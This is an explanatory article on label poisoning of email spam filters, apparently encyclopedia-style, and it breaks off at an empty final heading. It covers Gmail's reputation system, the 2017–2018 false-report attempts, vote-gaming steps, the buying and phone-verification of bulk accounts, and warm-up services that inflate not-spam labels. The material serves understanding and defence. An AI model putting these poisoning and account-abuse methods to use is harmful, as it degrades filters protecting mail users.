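# Label poisoning of spam filters: how attackers use false user reports to retrain a filter

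## How a mail filter learns from its users

A spam filter is a program that separates incoming email the recipient probably wants from email they probably don't. Each big webmail service runs one filter for all its users. Gmail, the largest, has more than 2.5 billion users, according to *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), and blocks more than 99.9% of the spam, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) sent to them.

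Engineers once tried to catch spam with hand-written text patterns. Mike Hearn, who spent four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, describes one such pattern in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014), a message to a mailing list on secure messaging. It silently discarded the mail of an Italian woman called Olivia Gradina because her name contains "viagra" (Oli**via Gra**dina). Filters now learn mostly from examples, many of which come from users, who click one button to report spam that the filter let through and another to report wanted mail that it blocked.

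Anyone with an account, including a spammer, can report a message as spam or not spam. Label poisoning means putting wrong labels on real examples so that the filter learns something false. An attacker does this to a mail service by filing false reports from many accounts, without touching the provider's code or stored model. Google has described at least four large attempts of this kind on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018.

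### From message to training example

Suppose a shop sends out a newsletter. When a copy reaches the mail service, the filter first reduces it to a list of features: the address of the sending machine, the sender's stated domain, the links, and the words. A classifier, which is a program that assigns examples to categories, then uses these features to mark the newsletter as spam or not spam.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, sets out in full the simple arithmetic used by SpamBayes, an open-source filter. SpamBayes scores each word using earlier mail. The score is the share of spam containing the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of wanted mail containing it. A word found in 20% of the spam and 5% of the wanted mail scores 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8. After some smoothing for rare words, the program combines the most informative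 scores into a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole message. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 passes as wanted mail, one scoring above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is tagged "unsure".

The classifier's decision boundary is the cut-off it has learned between spam and everything else. Most real filters draw this boundary through a space of thousands or millions of features. If the boundary moves, messages close to it change folders even though their text hasn't changed.

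If the newsletter scores low and lands in the inbox of someone who never asked for it, the filter has made a false negative, which means it has treated spam as wanted mail. A false positive is wanted mail treated as spam, such as the same newsletter going to the spam folder of a customer who signed up for it. Users can correct each kind of mistake with its own button. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* explains that pressing "Report spam" moves the message to the spam folder and sends a copy to Google, which may analyse it. Pressing "Not spam" moves a message out of the spam folder.

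Or the recipient does nothing, which is what usually happens.

The click, or the lack of one, becomes a label, which is the category attached to a training example. A filter's training data consists of old messages with their labels. Every count in the SpamBayes formula depends on these labels, since the program needs them to calculate what share of spam contains a given word. In retraining, the provider updates the filter with newly collected labels, so the next newsletter from the same shop goes through a slightly different filter. A provider can retrain in batches, which allows a wider choice of algorithms but leaves the filter out of date between rounds, or continuously, which brings in user feedback at once but is harder to tune. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009) described this trade-off in *Trusting Spam Reporters* and warned that a batch-trained filter may quickly fall to attackers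 unless its operator retrains it often.

### Gmail's early filter

The first release of Gmail used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, and Google soon replaced it with its own. The new system used a reputation score, a running estimate of how much of a sender's mail recipients want. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006), by the engineer who designed the system, describes the method. The system scored sending domains, after using two authentication standards to check that the mail came from the domain it named.

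Sender scores ran from 0 to 100. According to Hearn, the system classified about 30% of the mail from a sender with a score of 70 as spam. Each score was a moving average, so new evidence gradually displaced old evidence. Some of the evidence came from users pressing the buttons, and the rest, which Hearn called "auto feedbacks", came from the filter's own verdicts. User reports carried much more weight, which allowed the filter to correct mistakes that it would tend to confirm if it learned mainly from its own verdicts.

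*The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, is a second inside account of the system. The system kept statistics on the spam and wanted mail from each source, computed a score, and passed it to the other parts of the filter. Mail from sources with very low scores went straight to the spam folder. The engineers called this a simple form of online semi-supervised learning, meaning that the system updated continuously and extended a small number of human labels to a large amount of unlabelled mail. A separate learning system inferred new filtering rules from huge sets of messages. Both systems relied heavily on users' spam reports.

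Over time Google extended the scores from domains to other features of a message, such as the sites it linked to. Scores also spread between features. If a link with a bad score appeared in mail from an unknown machine, the machine got a bad score too. A spammer who changed everything except one link could therefore end up with bad scores on all the new features.

Speed mattered as much as accuracy. The system had to let mail from unknown senders through to find out whether people wanted it, so spammers tried to finish their campaigns before the score caught up. The first version computed scores in batches and took hours to settle. Google replaced it with one that recalculated them in real time. An old, undated Google help page, *So much time, so little spam*, described users as a community that "votes with their clicks" and told them that Gmail often blocked a new type of junk within minutes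 of its first appearance.

Hearn saw the trouble with voting. Scores need a lot of voters, so accounts have to be free, and if accounts are free then spammers can open them and mark their own mail as not spam. Security researchers call accounts of this sort Sybil accounts: many accounts under one party's control, posing as independent users. "This is not a theoretical problem," he wrote. (Accounts in bulk do cost something, because providers work to make them expensive.)

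### Gmail's filter now

Hearn left Google in January 2014, and the filter has changed a good deal since. In 2015 the company added artificial neural networks to catch spam that resembled wanted mail. TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI* said that years of "report spam" clicks had taught Google what people want. Google reported at the time that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox and that false positives were at 0.05%.

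*Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, by the Gmail product manager Kumaran (2022), is the fullest recent description of the whole filter. Kumaran summed it up as "machine learning powered by user feedback". Several AI filters look at the sending address, the domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail, and what users have done with that mail. He called user feedback "key to this filtering process" and said that users can both mark a message as spam and signal that a sender's mail belongs in the inbox.

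By the end of 2024 Google had added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Wen said it blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Another model supervises the older defences and weighs hundreds of signals when one of them flags a risky message. In principle, a model that reads a reported message could detect a false report by classifying the message differently from the user. Wen did not say whether the model can override a user's report, and he mentioned only reports of spam, not reports that a message is not spam.

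User reports still affect how Gmail treats mail. Google's *Gmail spam and authentication*, last updated in June 2026, asks users to mark the spam that reaches their inboxes so that Gmail can catch similar messages automatically. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells companies that send bulk mail to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam, which Google calculates daily, below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. Delivery begins to suffer above 0.1% and suffers more from 0.3%. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google kept the 0.3% limit as a condition of membership in a programme, announced in August 2026, meant to give US political committees an easier path past the usual filtering.

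None of these descriptions gives the weight of a single click or Google's retraining schedule. The reason is probably secrecy, which Hearn said filters rely on quite heavily "because it works well".

### The labels that never arrive

Users are poor labellers, mostly because they are busy with other things. Taylor and colleagues reported that many users rarely or never pressed the buttons, and that people who read their Gmail through another mail program often could not press them. Those who did press them marked only the filter's mistakes and did not confirm its correct decisions.

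The provider therefore has to guess the labels for everything else, and the natural guess is that an unreported message in the inbox was welcome. Hearn said that most not-spam labels came from users not marking a message at all. Suppose a new kind of spam gets past the filter and reaches 1,000 inboxes, where 200 people report it and 800 delete or ignore it. If each unreported copy counts as much as each report, the training data contains four "not spam" labels for every "spam" label. Taylor and colleagues described this danger, in which most copies of a new campaign are labelled "not spam" in the training set, and said they used several rules of thumb when sampling messages to avoid it.

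One remedy is to give reports more weight than silence. If each report counted ten times as much as a silence (an invented figure, for illustration), the same campaign would have 2,000 points against it and 800 in its favour. But false reports would also gain the extra weight.

The shortage of labels is worse in the spam folder. Taylor and colleagues noted that many users hardly ever look there. Gmail's own product manager was one of them. In *How our spam filter works* (Jackson, 2007), he wrote that he had found no legitimate mail in his spam folder and "eventually just stopped looking there". His experience suggests that the filter worked well, but users who don't check the folder don't label the mail in it. Google could have encouraged people to look by listing the most likely mistakes first. Its engineers saw the appeal but pointed out that the ranking would have been very useful to spammers,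 who routinely send test messages to see what gets through.

Zheleva and colleagues measured the imbalance between spam and not-spam reports, using 30 days of reports from a large email provider they did not name. Each day, users in their sample filed about 1.5 million spam reports and about 30,000 not-spam reports, a ratio of about fifty to one.

If an attacker had 1,000 accounts that each filed one false report a day, they would increase the daily number of spam reports by less than 0.1%, or the daily number of not-spam reports by more than 3%. To supply half of the spam reports in the sample, the attacker would have to file 1.5 million a day, while supplying half of the not-spam reports would take 30,000.

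Total report counts understate the attacker's advantage, because a filter uses reports to assess particular senders and messages. A user can file a spam report only on mail that reached the inbox, and a not-spam report only on mail that went to the spam folder. Once the filter has caught a campaign, its honest recipients have almost nothing left to report. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains that the spam rate shown to a sender may suddenly drop from high to zero because Gmail is now sending the mail to the spam folder, where few recipients see it. A spammer who marks his own advertisement as not spam in 1,000 accounts may well be filing the only user reports on it.

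The figures are limited to a sample of one provider's data from before 2009. A large share of the reports also does not mean an equal share of the influence, since the filter's own verdicts still lower the score and a provider can give less weight to reporters it has no reason to trust. Because ordinary users file so few not-spam reports, a sudden burst of 1,000 on a single campaign is both powerful and conspicuous. Still, Zheleva and colleagues thought that spammers would mostly want to report spam as not spam, and that the scarcity of genuine not-spam reports would make a system for recognising them harder to build.

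### Four ways to attack a filter

People often confuse false reports with the several other ways to beat a filter. A man who sells counterfeit watches by email might find that his advertisements keep going to spam.

A spammer might rewrite an advertisement, replacing letters in "watches" with Cyrillic lookalikes so that the filter no longer recognises the word. This attack, called evasion, makes the filter misclassify the new message without changing the filter itself. Google's defences against this trick include RETVec, a text-processing method that handles odd characters and misspellings. 9to5Google reported that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the earlier baseline.

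The watch seller might instead use content poisoning, sending messages designed to mislead the filter when it trains on them, even though everyone labels them correctly. Nelson and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes with spam emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The emails were labeled as spam in the training set, but the filter learned from them to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and it soon began blocking ordinary mail. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. The watch seller gains when users give up and switch it off.

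In label poisoning, a spammer leaves his advertisement unchanged but gives the filter a false label for it. He sends it to accounts he controls, finds it in their spam folders, and presses "Not spam" in each. This is called vote gaming. He can also report a rival's newsletter as spam. Hearn pointed out that vote gaming takes resources, because the filter extracts features from the message itself rather than from the report, so the spammer has to actually send the spam to his own accounts.

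The last route is model tampering, a direct change to the trained model, its stored parameters or its code. It requires no emails or user reports. An intruder at the provider, or a bribed employee, could open the stored table of reputation scores and change the score of the watch seller's domain from 5 to 95.

The boundary between content poisoning and label poisoning is less firm than the definitions suggest, since an attacker who controls both the text and the label can use both. Nelson and colleagues deliberately excluded this case by assuming that every attack email would enter training as spam. They remarked that attack emails labelled as wanted mail could do more damage, by getting spam into the inbox.

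The same researchers classified attacks on learning systems by influence, type of violation and specificity, a scheme they had proposed in an earlier paper. Influence describes how the attack works. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack probes the classifier with new messages without changing it. The type of violation describes the errors that result. An integrity violation produces false negatives, which let spam in, and an availability violation produces false positives, which cause wanted mail to be lost. Specificity describes whether the attack is targeted at one kind of message or indiscriminate, affecting a broad class of them.

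Vote gaming for a single watch advertisement is a causative, targeted attack on integrity. False spam reports against a rival's newsletter are also causative and targeted, but they attack availability. The dictionary emails are a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability, and the Cyrillic letters are an exploratory attack on integrity. Model tampering does not fit the scheme, because the intruder changes the classifier without going through the training data.

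## The attacks on Gmail's filter in 2017 and 2018

Almost all public information about the attempts to poison Gmail's filter comes from Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research in 2018. In April of that year he gave a talk called *How to successfully harness AI to combat fraud and abuse* at RSA, a computer security conference, and he wrote four articles based on it for his website. The last, *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), came out in May and covers the attempts in two sentences and a chart.

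Bursztein wrote that Google regularly saw "some of the most advanced spammer groups" trying to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting "massive amounts" of spam as not spam. He pointed to a chart and counted "at least four malicious large-scale attempts to skew our classifier" between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Google also promoted the talk on its official security blog. In *Leveraging AI to protect our users and the web*, Bursztein and Goodfellow (2018) linked to a recording and the slides. They also described a second Google talk at the same conference, on attacks against learning systems, including ones that plant training examples to teach a model the wrong behaviour. They did not mention the attempts on Gmail, so the evidence for those is the word of one well-placed employee. Outsiders could not check his count because only Google sees the reports.

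The chart is labeled "Gmail adversarial skewing attack", but Bursztein does not explain what it measures or how he decided where one attempt ended and the next began. The obvious guess is not-spam reports over time, with a burst for each attempt, but suspicious accounts or filter errors would fit his text equally well. Only a rise in errors would show that the spammers had some success, since a burst of reports would show just how hard they tried. The text supports only the claim that Google could distinguish at least four attempts.

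The dates are also imprecise. The four attempts came about once every two weeks if "early 2018" means January, or about once a month if it extends to the end of March. Bursztein gave no reason for the timing. He blamed the jump in bitcoin's price in late 2017 for a wave of people trying to mine it on Google's cloud service without paying, but he didn't link that to the spam reports. He wrote that Google saw such efforts "regularly", so there were probably others outside this period.

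### What the spammers were after

Bursztein called this kind of attack model skewing. He defined it as polluting the training data to shift the boundary between what a classifier treats as good and bad in the attacker's favour, and said it was the most common form of data poisoning that Google observed. His other example, from outside email, was an attacker who gets a classifier to pass particular malicious programs as harmless. He used a separate term, feedback weaponization, for reports aimed at legitimate content, so all four Gmail attempts were meant to let spam in.

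The plan depended on Google using not-spam reports to train its filter. Bursztein had mentioned this practice on his site in 2016, in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting Gmail users*.

Bursztein did not say whose spam the groups reported as wanted. Each group may have reported only its own advertisements, which is ordinary vote gaming, or the groups may have reported spam of every kind, hoping to make the whole filter more lenient. A watch seller promoting only his own advertisement faces few competing reports once the filter has caught it, but to loosen the filter for spam in general, he would have to compete with the labels on everybody's mail. Bursztein's remark about throwing the filter "off-track" suggests the broader aim, though a spammer has little reason to help deliver other people's spam.

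He also did not say which part of the filter the groups were trying to change. He wrote of "our classifier", although the same article lists a reputation system, a large linear classifier (one that adds up weighted evidence from many features), a deep learning classifier and "a few other secret techniques". Slides from 2016 by Gmail's security and anti-abuse team give rough figures for some of these parts. The linear classifier covered 91.7% of spam, a set of rules added 4.7 percentage points, and deep learning added 3.5.

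Because the filter has several layers, a spammer who changes one could still fail to reach the inbox. If false reports trained the linear classifier to accept the watch advertisement, the message would still have to get past the rules and the deep learning classifier. That protection is weaker if the layers learn from the same reports, because false labels could then corrupt more than one of them. Bursztein did not describe how Google divided the training data between the layers.

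### How large the attempts were

"Massive" is hard to quantify at a company of Google's size. *Harnessing AI to combat fraud and abuse*, Bursztein's first article in the series, says Gmail's filter scans hundreds of billions of emails a week for more than a billion users. A million false reports a week would be a tiny fraction of that traffic, but their effect depends on how many honest reports Google receives, which it has not published.

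False reports could make up most of Gmail's not-spam reports while remaining few compared with the number of wanted messages. In another part of the series, *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (2018), Bursztein put Gmail's false positive rate at 0.05%. Suppose that Gmail handled 100 billion wanted messages a week and that users reported one in every hundred of those wrongly sent to the spam folder as not spam (both figures are invented). The filter would misplace 50 million messages, and honest users would file 500,000 not-spam reports. If an attacker filed a million false ones, they would make up two thirds of all not-spam reports that week, but there would be only one false report for every 100,000 wanted messages.

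Bursztein's "large-scale" could describe an attack that supplied most of the not-spam labels or one that supplied a small fraction of them. His account does show that the attempts were large enough for the people running the world's biggest webmail filter to single them out. The idea that spammers might report their own mail as not spam was already old, and Hearn had called it a real problem in 2014. Bursztein's article adds the number of attempts and the period in which they happened.

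### Whether any spam got through

Bursztein wrote of groups "trying" and of "attempts", but he did not say whether any attempt moved the classifier's boundary or let extra spam into inboxes. He also did not name the groups or say how many accounts or reports they used, how long any attempt lasted, or how Google noticed them.

He gave more detail about other incidents in the same article. He said users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, were behind a campaign of one-star ratings against CNN's app. He also explained that Google caught the cloud miners by their machines' unusual pattern of resource use, and used this signal to curb the abuse. He did not describe a similar outcome for the Gmail attacks.

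Caution is the most likely reason for the silence about the outcome. Bursztein warned readers that the series deliberately left out technical details, and a spammer who learned how Google recognised the false reports could change his methods. Companies also generally prefer not to publicise their failures. Since either motive would explain the silence, it is poor evidence of whether the attacks succeeded.

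Gmail's published error rates don't show whether the attacks succeeded. The rates Bursztein gave in April 2018 match Google's figures from 2015, so they seem to be general descriptions of the service rather than new measurements taken after that winter's attacks. Even a new measurement might not have revealed a successful campaign. If Gmail received 10 billion spam messages a day (again an invented number), a campaign that got an extra million into inboxes would lower the share blocked from 99.90% to 99.89%.

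A spam filter's overall accuracy can hold steady while it misjudges one sender badly, as researchers at the security company Kaspersky found when they attacked one of their own models. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how they tried to make a neural network quarantine one chosen company's mail by adding imitations of that company's email headers, labelled as spam, to the training data. Once these made up more than about 5% of the data, the network was strongly inclined to quarantine the company's real mail. Yet its precision (the share of its spam verdicts that were right) and its recall (the share of spam it caught) hardly changed. One reason may be that the researchers had put the same proportion of poisoned examples into the test data, so a network that had learned to treat the company's headers as a sign of spam still scored well. The attack targeted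 wanted mail rather than spam, and Gmail is a different system, so the 5% figure can't be used to estimate how many reports the spammers needed.

The repeated attempts are good evidence that some spammers thought the attack worth trying, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Accounts cost money, and "advanced" groups presumably watch their returns, which is some reason to think they would have stopped if the attack was failing. But Bursztein wrote of groups in the plural, and four groups might each have tried once and given up. Or one group might have failed three times while adjusting its method. Spammers can also use the same accounts for other things, which reduces the money lost on an unsuccessful round of reporting.

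### How Google could tell

To count the attempts, Google had to distinguish malicious reports from mistaken or eccentric ones, even though honest users disagree about what spam is. In *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, the second article in the series, Bursztein noted that many Gmail users report mailing lists they chose to join but have lost interest in. A report that contradicts the filter is therefore not proof of bad faith. Google must have had further evidence before it called the reports malicious, perhaps that many accounts had acted together.

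The same article advises anyone running such a system to watch for a drop in detected attacks or a spike in user reports. A drop in detections could mean that the filter has begun to accept what it used to block. Bursztein did not say whether either signal exposed the attempts on Gmail, or whether Google noticed them as they happened or only later, from its records.

His count can include only the attempts that Google noticed, so it is a minimum, as he indicates with "at least". Spammers who file huge numbers of reports in a short time are the easiest to notice. A group that spread a few thousand reports over several months might never have appeared on the chart. The episode shows that Google could detect some large false-reporting attacks, but not how many smaller ones it missed.

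### Later versions of the story

Retellings tend to oversimplify the episode. Securelist correctly reported that advanced spam groups "tried" to contaminate Google's training data, but it left out the dates and the number of attempts, and later referred to "the attack on Google's anti-spam model". This could easily lead a reader to think that there was a single attack and that it worked. Bursztein described at least four attempts, in a period that began in 2017, so any account of one attack in 2018 is wrong. He never said that the spammers broke the filter.

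The meaning of "model skewing" has also drifted. The Kaspersky researchers used the term for their own experiment, but they assumed that the attacker would send real spam and that the company's software would label it correctly. That makes it content poisoning, whereas the Gmail groups supplied false labels. In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, included model skewing in its top ten for machine learning. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) describes it as an attack through the feedback process, which is close to what happened at Gmail. The OWASP entry, in the Japanese translation *ML08:2023 モデル歪曲 (Model Skewing)*, defines it more broadly to include any manipulation of the distribution of training data. Its recommended defences include digital signatures and checksums to prove that feedback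 is authentic. These would help against someone who forged or altered reports on their way to the provider, but not against a spammer who submits false reports from his own account.

This attack is easy to confuse with another incident from the same spring. On 22 April 2018, two days after Google's blog post about the RSA talks, SiliconANGLE's *Gmail spam attack pretends to have been sent by users themselves* reported that people were finding spam in their inboxes that appeared to come from their own addresses. Google said the problem affected a "small subset of users". Spam clearly reached inboxes in that case, but the spammers had forged the sender's address, and nothing in the report involved false labels.

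Google does not appear to have added anything to Bursztein's account since. In February 2019 it announced that new machine learning tools were blocking about 100 million more spam messages a day. CircleID's *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI* (2019) relays the company's explanation that machine learning can find patterns that human rule-writers miss. The Daily Dot's *Gmail spam filter not working* quotes a spokesperson who repeated the company's usual description of the filter. Bursztein's later RSA talk, *Malicious Documents Emerging Trends*, covered Gmail's defences against dangerous attachments.

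## How attackers get enough accounts to cast false reports

Users can report only the mail in their own mailboxes. The watch seller could send a thousand copies of his advertisement to one account and mark each as not spam, but a provider can easily discount a thousand votes from one mailbox. One vote from each of a thousand mailboxes looks more like the response of a crowd of customers. Criminals also need spare accounts because companies quickly find and close fraudulent ones, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023).

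Attackers can register new accounts in bulk or steal accounts from real people. They can also buy accounts that someone else has already registered or stolen.

### Accounts registered in bulk

Gmail was open only to invited users when it launched in 2004, and Google let anyone sign up from 2006. Hearn (2012) said in the conference talk *Abuse At Scale* that teams of people then solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop programs from signing up, for $1 per thousand, and that within months more than half of the mail leaving Gmail was spam.

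Google wanted accounts to stay free for ordinary people but cost money for anyone who needed thousands, which Hearn called "theoretically impossible". It partly succeeded. Hearn contributed a system that generated encrypted programs to run during sign-up and recognise automated scripts. He could follow the results in a Russian account shop's price list, where Gmail accounts rose from about $25 per thousand when the work began to about $100 by 2014, compared with $10 per thousand for Hotmail accounts.

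The phone check made it hard to raise the price of accounts further. Large websites ask a user who looks suspicious to enter a code sent to a phone number, so that honest people flagged by mistake can continue. But at about $100 per thousand accounts, a seller could buy SIM cards in bulk, use up their numbers and still make a profit.

Many sellers verified accounts with phone numbers from online services, which were cheaper than SIM cards. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven merchants, at prices from $85 to $500 per thousand. All the accounts worked on delivery, but 68% were disabled within a month. The researchers found that sellers commonly solved a CAPTCHA to get a phone number from a free text-message service, then used that number to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's internet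 phone service. Each of the five could verify five Google accounts, so one solved CAPTCHA yielded 25 accounts. This method produced 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, the paper on the same study, links a 30–40% drop in the market price of phone-verified accounts to the abuse of free internet phone services and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Google then restricted internet phone numbers, and the price returned to its earlier level. Thomas and colleagues suggested that providers watch these prices for early signs that their defences are failing. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the share verified through the most abused phone carrier had fallen from 80% to 12%, but the merchants had already found some new internet phone services.

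Recent prices are harder to compare. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), an August survey of account shops, lists a Chinese-language shop that sold Gmail accounts from 9.9 yuan, or about $1.37 each. Another shop, selling accounts on eleven platforms including Gmail, asked between $2.10 and $40. A thousand accounts at $1.37 would cost $1,370, more than ten times Hearn's figure, but these are asking prices for single accounts, and a bulk buyer would probably pay less. The Chinese-language shop's prices are also inconsistent, since it offered three-month-old accounts for 6.6 yuan, below its stated minimum.

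Passing the phone check is still cheap in many countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, puts the average price of getting one fake account past a text-message check at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. These averages cover hundreds of platforms, not Gmail alone. Roughly a decade earlier, Thomas and colleagues found people paying about $0.20 for the same service.

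Cheap phone verification doesn't always work. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large supplier and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms now block many virtual numbers but struggle to tell a physical SIM card in a seller's rack from one in a customer's phone.

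In December 2023, Microsoft said that one Vietnam-based group, which it called Storm-1152, had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell. Microsoft obtained a court order and took the group's websites offline. The group later re-formed, according to the identity-management company Okta, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024.

### Accounts stolen from real users

According to Hearn, bulk sign-ups on Gmail ended in April 2010, when spammers began breaking into existing accounts instead. Each day they tried more than a million sets of login details and got into more than 100,000 accounts. Hacked websites were a good source of passwords because many people use the same one everywhere. Google built a system that estimated the risk of each login as it happened, and Hearn said that two years later web hijacking on Gmail had largely disappeared.

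Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) compared webmail services using streams of otherwise legitimate email. Over eight months, about one in 115 messages from Yahoo was spam, compared with one in 325 from Hotmail and fewer than one in 4,800 from Gmail. Most of the webmail accounts that sent this spam had been stolen from real users. These figures cover only accounts that sent spam, but an account can cast false reports without sending any email.

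A stolen account hides an attacker better than a new one because it may have a history of years of ordinary mail, including real not-spam reports. Sellers charge more for older accounts, and DomainTools warned that some sellers register accounts and leave them unused for months to get past checks on new users. Others sell hijacked accounts.

An attacker can lose a stolen account if its owner notices a strange login and changes the password. The owner is more likely to notice advertisements sent to all her friends than a "Not spam" report on a message in a folder she never opens. The provider can't simply delete the account, since it belongs to a customer.

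Attackers can get some stolen logins for free. HEROIC's *The HOTMAIL VALID TXT CLOUD Breach Gave Hackers Everything They Need* (2026) describes a file, shared on the messaging app Telegram, of 3,273 Hotmail and Outlook logins that someone had already checked. HEROIC sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but the file it describes is small for this trade.

### Vote gaming step by step

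Suppose the watch seller has 1,000 accounts and a new machine to send from. He adds his own addresses to a list of 100,000 strangers and starts the campaign.

The filter has no record of the machine, so the first copies get through. Some of the strangers report the advertisement as spam. The machine's reputation score falls, and later copies go to the spam folder, including those addressed to the watch seller's accounts. A program then marks the advertisement as not spam in each of these accounts. The filter counts each click as evidence that the machine's score is too low. Enough clicks restore the score, and the next copies reach inboxes.

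But when the strangers see the advertisement in their inboxes again, some of them report it again, so the watch seller's false votes will probably keep it there only temporarily. He can repeat the process until the honest reports outweigh his own or the provider closes his accounts.

Delaying a block is worth paying for, because a spammer needs a new sending address once a filter has learned to block the old one. Hearn recalled that getting new addresses was a problem for spammers. If false votes double the life of each address, the spammer needs half as many.

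### The study that counted the voters

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) named vote gaming in *Spam or ham?* and measured it using four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. In their model of the attack, the spammer uses bots (programs he controls remotely) to operate large collections of stolen accounts. These accounts send spam and also vote "not spam" on the spam they receive. The filter then mistakes spam for legitimate mail, and the spammer's IP addresses (the network addresses of his sending machines) stay in use for longer.

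The researchers concluded that existing detectors could not catch this, since most were designed to catch something else. *BotGraph*, an earlier paper on detecting such accounts, deals with bots that signed up for millions of webmail accounts and sent billions of spam messages from them. A detector that looks for outgoing spam will miss an account that only votes. The votes also look innocent, because honest people mark messages in their spam folders as "not spam" too.

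Ramachandran and colleagues used clustering, which groups similar items without needing examples already labelled as good or bad. Clustering suits this problem because a spammer's accounts have to work together. If 500 accounts whose owners have no visible connection all approve mail from the same twelve obscure machines in the same month, any one of those votes could be a mistake or a matter of taste, but honest users would hardly ever produce the whole pattern. In his doctoral thesis, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), Ramachandran relied more generally on the same weakness, which is that a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network.

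The researchers also designed their method to work quickly at a large scale, because ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one in a reasonable time.

The method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. A false positive here is an innocent account flagged as compromised, not a wanted message treated as spam. The researchers rated the method nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods for finding bots that send spam from stolen accounts.

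This is much firmer evidence of false voting than Bursztein's brief mention of the attempts on Gmail, because it is based on a dataset and a count. If each of the 1.1 million accounts had voted only once in the four months, they would have cast about 9,000 votes a day. A few years earlier, Zheleva and colleagues counted about 30,000 not-spam reports a day in their sample. The two datasets may come from different providers, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

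The 1.1 million accounts were only suspected, and even a low error rate matters at this scale. If the provider had 50 million honest accounts (an invented figure) and the method wrongly flagged 0.17% of them, it would flag 85,000 honest accounts. That would make it a poor basis for closing accounts automatically, though ignoring the flagged accounts' votes would be safer. The data is also more than fifteen years old. A spammer who knows about clustering can split his accounts into small groups and have each group approve a different mixture of mail, though each sending address then gets fewer votes.

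### Warm-up services

Some companies openly sell a service that resembles vote gaming. Their customers are mostly businesses that send "cold email", meaning unsolicited sales messages to strangers. A new address has no reputation, so the customer connects it to a pool of other customers' mailboxes. Software then sends messages between the mailboxes, opens the messages, and marks them as not spam. The industry calls this warming up the address.

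Warmup Inbox's *New Gmail Update* promises that all its warm-up emails "will be marked as nonspam" and offers 250 of them a day on its Pro plan. It pitches them as a way to stay within Google's limits for spam reports. A recruiter who sends 100 emails to strangers and gets one spam report has a rate of 1%, far above the 0.3% that Google tells senders never to reach. If she adds 250 warm-up emails that nobody reports, her rate falls to one in 350, or just under 0.29%, even though her real emails are no more welcome. This works only if Google counts the warm-up emails, and Warmup Inbox says that mail to Google Workspace, Google's paid service for organisations, doesn't count towards the rate.

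The mailboxes in a warm-up pool are real, and unlike the owners of stolen accounts, their owners have agreed to take part. The labels are still false, since nobody wanted the messages. GMass ran one of the largest pools, with more than 80,000 accounts at a time. When it closed the service, it acknowledged that warm-up systems put strain on Google's systems "in service of fooling their systems".

GMass shut its pool on 31 January 2023. It said Google had told it a couple of months earlier to stop or lose access to the Gmail API, which lets other companies' software work with Gmail accounts. Saleshandy described a similar notice from Google in *We are shutting down our email warm-up services for Google accounts*. All of this information comes from the affected companies, which disagree about what Google forbade. GMass understood that Google considered any warm-up a breach of its terms, and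 Saleshandy stopped the service for all Google accounts, free or paid. Growbots, another sales-email company, described a narrower ban on tools that connect through the API, and kept its service running for Outlook and other mail systems.

The difference matters because a warm-up service can also get into mailboxes through IMAP, a standard that mail programs have long used to read and move messages on a server. lemwarm switched to IMAP in August 2022, before GMass closed. GMass considered doing the same but expected Google to notice and possibly penalize its customers. Readers and rival companies soon recommended other services below GMass's announcement.

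The warm-up business has survived the shutdown of GMass's service. InboxAlly's *GMass Email Warm-Up Shutdown & The Best Alternatives* advertises that its service doesn't depend on the Gmail API and uses real people to interact with the mail. In June 2026 Shnaider, in *Why Warmy is the best Gmass alternative for warming up email*, was still offering Warmy to former GMass customers. He wrote that more than 1.5 million accounts had relied on GMass's warm-up, which is hard to reconcile with GMass's own figure of 80,000, even allowing for customers who came and went. Companies that sell warm-up are also the main source of claims that it works. GMass said warm-up had made a difference but was never the "one true magic bullet" that people took it for.

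### The cost of a false report

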